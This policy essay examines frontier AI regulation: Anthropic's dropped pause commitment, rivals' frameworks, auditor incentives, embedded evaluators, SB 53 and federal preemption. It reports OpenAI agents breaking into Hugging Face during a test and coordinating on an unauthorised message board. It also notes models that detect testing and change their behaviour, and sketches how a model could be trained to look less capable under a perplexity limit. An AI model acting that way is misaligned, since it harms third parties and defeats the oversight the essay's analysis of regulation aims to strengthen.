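Anthropic's main defence is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If it stopped alone, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and 60 percent when another company does so in its place, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

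The example leaves out that a pause might also persuade governments to act. Suppose a pause could bring about a law that slowed every company and raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Anthropic should pause if it thought the chance of that law was above about 57 percent. Disagreement over the pause is therefore partly disagreement about how governments would respond. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have spurred action, whereas a company that admits to high risk in a report justifying a release will not get the same reaction.

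GovAI also describes a problem with promises that a company is unlikely to keep. If declaring a model dangerous would trigger a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that the model isn't dangerous. The escape clause similarly tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. With no pause commitment, staff can report a high risk without stopping the company's work. This would make their judgements more honest, but they would also have less effect on what the company does.

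Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. GovAI thinks the company failed to correct that impression, and that some people may now reasonably doubt its new promises. GovAI also worries that companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP will use the change as an excuse to weaken them, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. On balance, GovAI came to prefer an honest policy to a pause commitment it had never expected Anthropic to honour.

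GovAI also argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, then Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In early 2026 the company's efforts seemed to fall short of that. By November its chief executive was proposing federal legislation that would include limits on the pace of development.

### Rivals' promises also depend on one another

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. Version 3.0 of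 Anthropic's policy moved the company closer to this position.

Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A Meta model would not qualify for that level if people could already get the same help from a competitor's model.

Each clause is a reasonable precaution for the company that wrote it, but if four companies have such clauses and a fifth releases a dangerous model without safeguards, all four may lower their own. SB 53 would probably not prevent this, because it holds a company to its own framework, and a framework can contain an escape clause. A law that set a minimum level of protection would stop one careless company from freeing the others from their promises. This gives a careful company a reason to want such a law even if compliance costs it as much as it costs its rivals.

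### Does Anthropic have a cost advantage?

The known burden of the current safeguards looks manageable. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it had expected the security standard alone to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Its researchers reported in early 2025 that their classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A newer version, described in January 2026, added only about 1 percent to computing costs.

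Anthropic could gain an advantage by keeping these improvements to itself, but its strategy is to share them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, describes a race to the top in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. The promise to match a rival's better safeguards at similar cost also depends on companies being able to copy one another. In Puller's simulation, firms stopped investing in cleaner technology when most of what they learned leaked to competitors. Anthropic keeps investing, so it must have other motives, such as conviction, reputation or the need to make its own products safe enough to sell.

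Anthropic therefore shows little sign of having the lasting cost advantage that would make it prefer a law to having no standard at all. It looks more like the committed firm in the earlier worked example, which gains when a law binds its rivals but would gain more by abandoning its standard.

Unlike the cost of running classifiers, delays reduce a company's lead. If a company is three months ahead, delaying its next model by six weeks shrinks its lead by almost half. A law that delays every company it covers by six weeks would not change their order, but the leader would still lose ground to companies outside the law's reach, such as those in China, which are further behind.

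### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic tested this reasoning nine months after it dropped the pause commitment. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

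According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. A rival does not have to divert staff in this way.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that employees would have a reason to expose such a public statement if it were false.

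Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced that it would delay training its latest model. The company had listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that safety pays, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption circulated that weekend and could also have moved the price.

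Anthropic wants the law to require more than the company is willing to do alone, which reverses the usual pattern of the law catching up with a leading firm's stricter standard. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. One would expect this difference if waiting hurts a company mainly when its rivals don't wait too.

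### Do customers pay for a stricter standard?

Amodei argues that the market rewards responsible companies, and his clearest evidence comes from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company makes such sacrifices only sometimes.

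One very large customer, the US Defense Department, penalised Anthropic for its restrictions. The department, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, the same week that Anthropic released version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that an adversary could use to compromise military systems. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

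The threat to Anthropic went well beyond the lost contract, because Hegseth said that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Anthropic argued that the law applied only to the contractors' work for the department, and it sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

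The restrictions came from Anthropic's rules on how customers may use Claude, which are separate from the RSP. They were also a private standard stricter than the law, and Anthropic kept them despite much more direct pressure than it had faced over the pause commitment. Within hours of Hegseth's decision, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said included protections against the same two uses. A buyer that can turn to a competitor has less need to accept a supplier's conditions, so a company in Anthropic's position would benefit from a law that bound every supplier. But the dissatisfied customer in this case was part of the government that would have to enforce such a law.

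Some consumers took Anthropic's side, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. But downloading a free app does not show that people would pay more for a company's safety standards. If they would, Anthropic might even have a reason to resist a strict law, as the leader does in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model.

### How well do companies keep voluntary promises?

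The best-documented early test concerns eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing their models and protecting the weights from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and graded the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 had disclosed nothing that earned credit, but some may have had good security that they kept private.

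More recent measures, such as the Midas Project's grades for the Seoul commitments, are less systematic. Anthropic also grades itself. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports that it met one research goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do this combined. By April it had also met two easier goals, launching a set of security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 and another in August, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows.

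This is a better record than the dropped pause commitment might suggest, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results. A company that writes its own rules can always improve its compliance record by promising less, so a count of kept promises can mean little. In its review of the RSP's first year, Anthropic found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which may be true, but the longer one is also easier to meet.

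## Whether a regulator can check compliance

Most of the evidence on how well Anthropic keeps its promises comes from Anthropic. A law needs better evidence, because a rule binds a company's rivals only if an outsider can tell who breaks it. Verifiability is how easily an outsider can tell.

In the earlier two-firm example, a rival that falsely claims to comply leaves the leader worse off than having no standard. The rival earns 427 by cheating and 196 by complying, so only an expected penalty above 231 will deter it. If the regulator catches cheats one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 2,310, which is more than five years of the cheat's profits.

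### How Volkswagen passed the test

A limit on car exhaust is about as easy to check as a safety standard can be. A laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, collects the exhaust and divides the weight of each pollutant by the distance driven. The result, in grams per mile or kilometre, is either above the limit or not.

Volkswagen cheated on this test for years. Software in its diesel engines recognised a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide.

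Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted the cheating after American regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models.

The engineers could measure the emissions the law limited, in the same units, without Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its training records. There is also no unit for dangerous capability comparable to grams per mile for emissions.

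### What a capability evaluation can settle

A capability evaluation gives a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as solving problems in a virology laboratory or breaking into a practice computer network, and scores the results. The score depends partly on the instructions and tools the testers provide, so a model may score low because the testers didn't know how to get its best work. A model may also score high without being dangerous, since answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one.

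Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic looked for better evidence, including from an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

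Suppose that 95 percent of dangerous models pass a set of biology tests, but so do 80 percent of harmless ones. If an expert initially thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, a pass raises that chance only to 54 percent. A fail would lower it to 20 percent, but the newest models seldom fail. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

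Testing the finished model also misses some of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument follows from the fact that much of a safety framework is a process standard.

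A regulator can more easily check whether a company followed its framework than whether the framework was good enough. Records can show that the company ran a test before releasing a model and switched on a filter afterwards, but experts may disagree about whether the test results justified the release. A framework with specific dates and measures gives an auditor more to check than a vague one.

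### Who does the checking now?

California relies mainly on what companies publish and report to the state. The company is usually the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. An employee who disagrees can go to the authorities, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection.

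Illinois will add annual audits from 2028. In Europe, the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, although CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require such evaluation. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and conduct its own evaluation of a model.

The American federal government tests models by agreement with their developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models before release, according to CSIS. An executive order in June 2026 set up a broader system for this access but kept participation voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

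AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A test written into law in 2023 would probably be little help to a regulator assessing 2026 models. But transparency only helps if someone can check that the disclosures are true.

### The auditor's incentives

Audits are supposed to solve this problem, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor may replace one whose findings it dislikes with a more lenient one the next year. Auditors who know this may compete to be lenient. SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire its own auditor, and the Illinois provision follows that bill closely.

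Suppose an auditor finds a violation, and reporting it carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client. If the auditor hides the violation and is found out, it loses all its clients. With ten equally valuable clients, hiding the violation loses more business on average if the chance of discovery is above 5 percent. With two clients, the chance has to be above 25 percent. The state laws place their main duties on a handful of very large developers, so an auditor specializing in frontier AI would probably have few clients and a strong reason to keep each one.

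A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their plants polluted less.

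A regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, using a fee on developers. Rechecking their work would be harder than measuring a chimney again, because a second inspector may reasonably disagree with the first about a model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

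Licensing auditors is another possible remedy. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, the United States created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board can revoke the registration of an auditor that breaks the rules. A licensing body for AI auditors would need staff who could judge the auditors' work, and many people with that expertise work for AI companies or have close ties to them. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave very few auditors to license.

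### Assessors inside the companies

Some evaluators avoid the payment problem by taking no money from the companies they assess, but they still depend on those companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI both widened that access in autumn 2026, though no law required them to.

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the six-member team's published conclusions but can make the team remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

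On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR interviewed employees and studied internal data over eleven weeks, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

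Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

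METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just short of a doubling, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

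This partly answers the criticism that METR is too close to Anthropic to disagree with it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR had too few staff, that some of them had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. METR's willingness to criticise doesn't answer Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. Anthropic could still end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor.

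OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table draws on the companies' announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

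| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
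| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, though Apollo says it cannot ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain publicly how these limits affected its work.

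Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, even though Apollo's argument for embedded assessment rests largely on the risks of internal use. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is meant to be independent, but it is not a regulator. The nuclear industry's inspection body had more force because its findings could lead the government to shut down a plant.

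### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has produced little public evidence about whether companies comply. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 aims to generate evidence for later policy, because governments risk choosing bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. A year after the law passed, they recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it unsettled how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort the reports it receives.

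The most prominent incident of the year occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A break-in at another company does not by itself cause harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic, and developers must report a model's deception only when it happens outside tests. Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower one.

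Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from a separate investigation that METR published in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. SB 53 did not require this investigation, so a company could have complied with the law without the state learning any of these details.

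California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The state claims that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 mostly leaves each company to decide for itself.

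The state does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. That could mean that companies are complying, or that the state cannot detect violations. The statute does not require annual, anonymised summaries of incident reports until January 2027, and those summaries will cover only what companies and members of the public must or choose to report.

### One number for every model?

OpenAI has suggested a measure that looks more like grams per mile. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the idea of using perplexity as the measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

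Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the tester records the probability it gave to the one that came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

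The calculation is attractive to a regulator because it requires no expert to judge answers, and the score keeps changing even after models pass every quick test of biology. But the score does not measure danger directly. Two models could predict text equally well while only one had safeguards against helping someone build a weapon.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks but not at predicting text.

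A limit would also give companies a reason to make their model look less capable than it is, whereas they normally want a high score on a test of ability. A developer might train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact, much as Volkswagen's software changed how the engine ran in the laboratory. To prevent this, a regulator would have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test on the same version of the model that the company uses. It would also need to correct for differences in how companies divide text into pieces, since these change the score. For unreleased models, the regulator would need access that only the company can now give.

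## How AI companies lobby over the level of the law, and federal preemption

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked American governments for binding safety rules in 2026. Anthropic backed a series of increasingly strict state bills, while OpenAI asked states to pass matching laws until Congress could replace them with a single national one.

### Two strategies for state law

When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Amodei explained the company's thinking in a post on 7 December 2026, which a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), reproduces in translation. He traces the strategy to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic had concluded that the bill would fail unless at least one large AI company supported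 it or stayed neutral, and all of them detested it. Amodei drafted several alternative versions and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even an amended bill was too strict.

Anthropic then accepted a bill that a large rival could tolerate and planned to ask for more later. Amodei says SB 53's author had to compromise until a large company other than Anthropic was at least neutral. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key role in the Illinois law. He also says Anthropic wrote an earlier, stronger draft that contributed to SB 53. That claim is hard to assess because he gives no details of the draft, and the transparency proposal Anthropic published in 2025 was one of the two least demanding texts CSIS compared.

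This strategy depends on each law making a stricter one easier to pass, and on legislators rarely loosening the rules afterward. A company that already reports incidents to California loses little by also reporting them to Illinois, so it has less reason to fight the parts of a new bill that repeat an old one. Supporters then have to win the argument for only one or two new duties at a time. New York, for example, set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's usual one and a higher penalty for repeat violations, and Illinois added annual audits.

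A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The evaluators would assess the catastrophic risks from the models themselves, which the Illinois audits do not require.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism" because states write the rule first and Congress then adopts it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, listed three elements that every state should share: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned in July that further additions would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that regulators would struggle to enforce, and that companies would spend engineers' time on paperwork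 instead of safety. He also argued that states lack the classified information and technical staff to judge threats to national security.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a larger role, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate matters such as child protection and energy.

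OpenAI and Anthropic have often backed the same bills. OpenAI lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it has supported, and Anthropic supported all three. They disagree about what should follow the Illinois law. OpenAI treated the Illinois audit as completing the common set of rules, while Anthropic treated it as one more step. OpenAI also says it supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. This could be consistent with the reported split, because OpenAI has said it would rather have Congress than the states require technical assessments of models. It could therefore accept an annual audit in Massachusetts and still object to evaluations every four months.

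### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can preempt state law by setting either a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones, while a ceiling bars both.

Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, California and New York have laws at 3, Illinois has one at 4, and Massachusetts is considering one at 6. Congress then passes a law at 5. If the federal law is a floor, companies must meet at least 5 in every state, and Massachusetts can still pass its bill. Developers would probably follow much of that bill in other states too. If the federal law is a ceiling, the Massachusetts bill would have no effect and the level would stay at 5.

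Even the ceiling raises the level at first, from 4 to 5, but it prevents states from going higher later. Without a ceiling, the chance that some state goes higher grows with the number of states that can act. If ten legislatures each have an independent 10 percent chance of passing a stricter law in a given year, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will do so within a year and a 96 percent chance within three. A floor leaves all ten free to pass stricter laws. Only a ceiling stops these increases, because it leaves them to Congress, which rarely passes anything, instead of to the most willing of the fifty state legislatures.

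A federal ceiling need not freeze the standard if Congress lets an agency raise it. Congress has also allowed exceptions to earlier ceilings, such as California's waivers for car emissions and the older state rules that survived the 2016 chemical law. Under OpenAI's plan, whether the standard froze would depend largely on how often Congress updated it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". But a state that had to match its neighbours could not be the first to try a new rule.

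### The case against state rules

Many technology investors and the Trump administration object to state regulation of AI in general. They mainly argue that fifty sets of rules would burden startups most, because startups cannot afford a lawyer for each state. This argument is reasonable for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to small companies, but much weaker for the frontier safety laws, which place most of their duties on the largest developers.

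They also argue that a strict state AI law in effect regulates companies in other states, a power the US Constitution leaves to Congress. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of that pork came from elsewhere. A company could still win by showing that a law discriminates against out-of-state companies or burdens trade far more than it benefits the state. That would be difficult with SB 53, because it treats all large developers alike and several of the biggest are Californian.

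Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national framework, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption without them. Amodei describes such funding as a way to counter Leading the Future.

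Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Governors who had campaigned for tougher rules on data centres also won in several states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. These results are weak evidence about the effect of either side's spending, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Data centres are also a different issue from frontier safety, and a voter who is angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on how a company tests its models.

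### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws included no federal standard to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to make the ban more acceptable by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. Anthropic opposed these attempts, and Amodei says this took up much of the company's policy work in 2025 and 2026.

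President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked for a proposal for national legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so states could still pass AI laws, though the federal government might sue them.

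In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the legal research institute LawAI. That same week, OpenAI released its blueprint, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). CSIS finds that the state laws' core elements have inspired work on a possible federal bill, as reverse federalism predicts.

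Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and the evaluators would have to meet standards and hold a licence. It would also preempt state laws that govern frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace them with a federal rule. Lehane called the June draft "a productive step forward".

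Anthropic had already stated its terms for such an exchange in mid-2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied its new policy framework, argued that transparency was no longer enough and that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Amodei says this made Anthropic the first large AI company to support audits and tests that could lead the government to block a model's release.

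### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lehane's warning about policy creep appeared on 15 July. Later that month the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and that California's law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in. On 21 August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so and that it had once opposed the law, although the company now lists SB 53 among those it has supported.

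OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. By September, OpenAI also wanted to require developers to notify victims promptly in writing. These proposals match the facts of the break-in so closely that the break-in almost certainly prompted them. They are also narrow, because they would not cover a model that escaped its developer's controls without reaching anyone else's systems.

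It is less certain that the incident explains why OpenAI went on to endorse four more California bills on 9 September. All four had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency |
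| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for it, to follow federal screening standards |

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in what AI models could do and did not mention the break-in. Two of the bills, on chatbots and synthetic DNA, have little to do with the break-in. SB 813 is the most interesting of the four because Lehane had argued in July against leaving technical reviews to the states. He still preferred a federal system for assessing models but now accepted a Californian one in the meantime.

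OpenAI had another reason to support stricter rules that summer. Its models had just attacked someone else's computers, so it had an interest in showing that it took safety seriously. A company can also influence a new rule more easily by proposing one than by resisting. The break-in probably explains when OpenAI changed its position better than how far it was willing to go.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

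On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several respects.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above the state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

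Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why this would make blocking a model difficult. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He also argued that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

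The draft would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves as qualified, and the developers they assessed could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules are meant to prevent that kind of competition.

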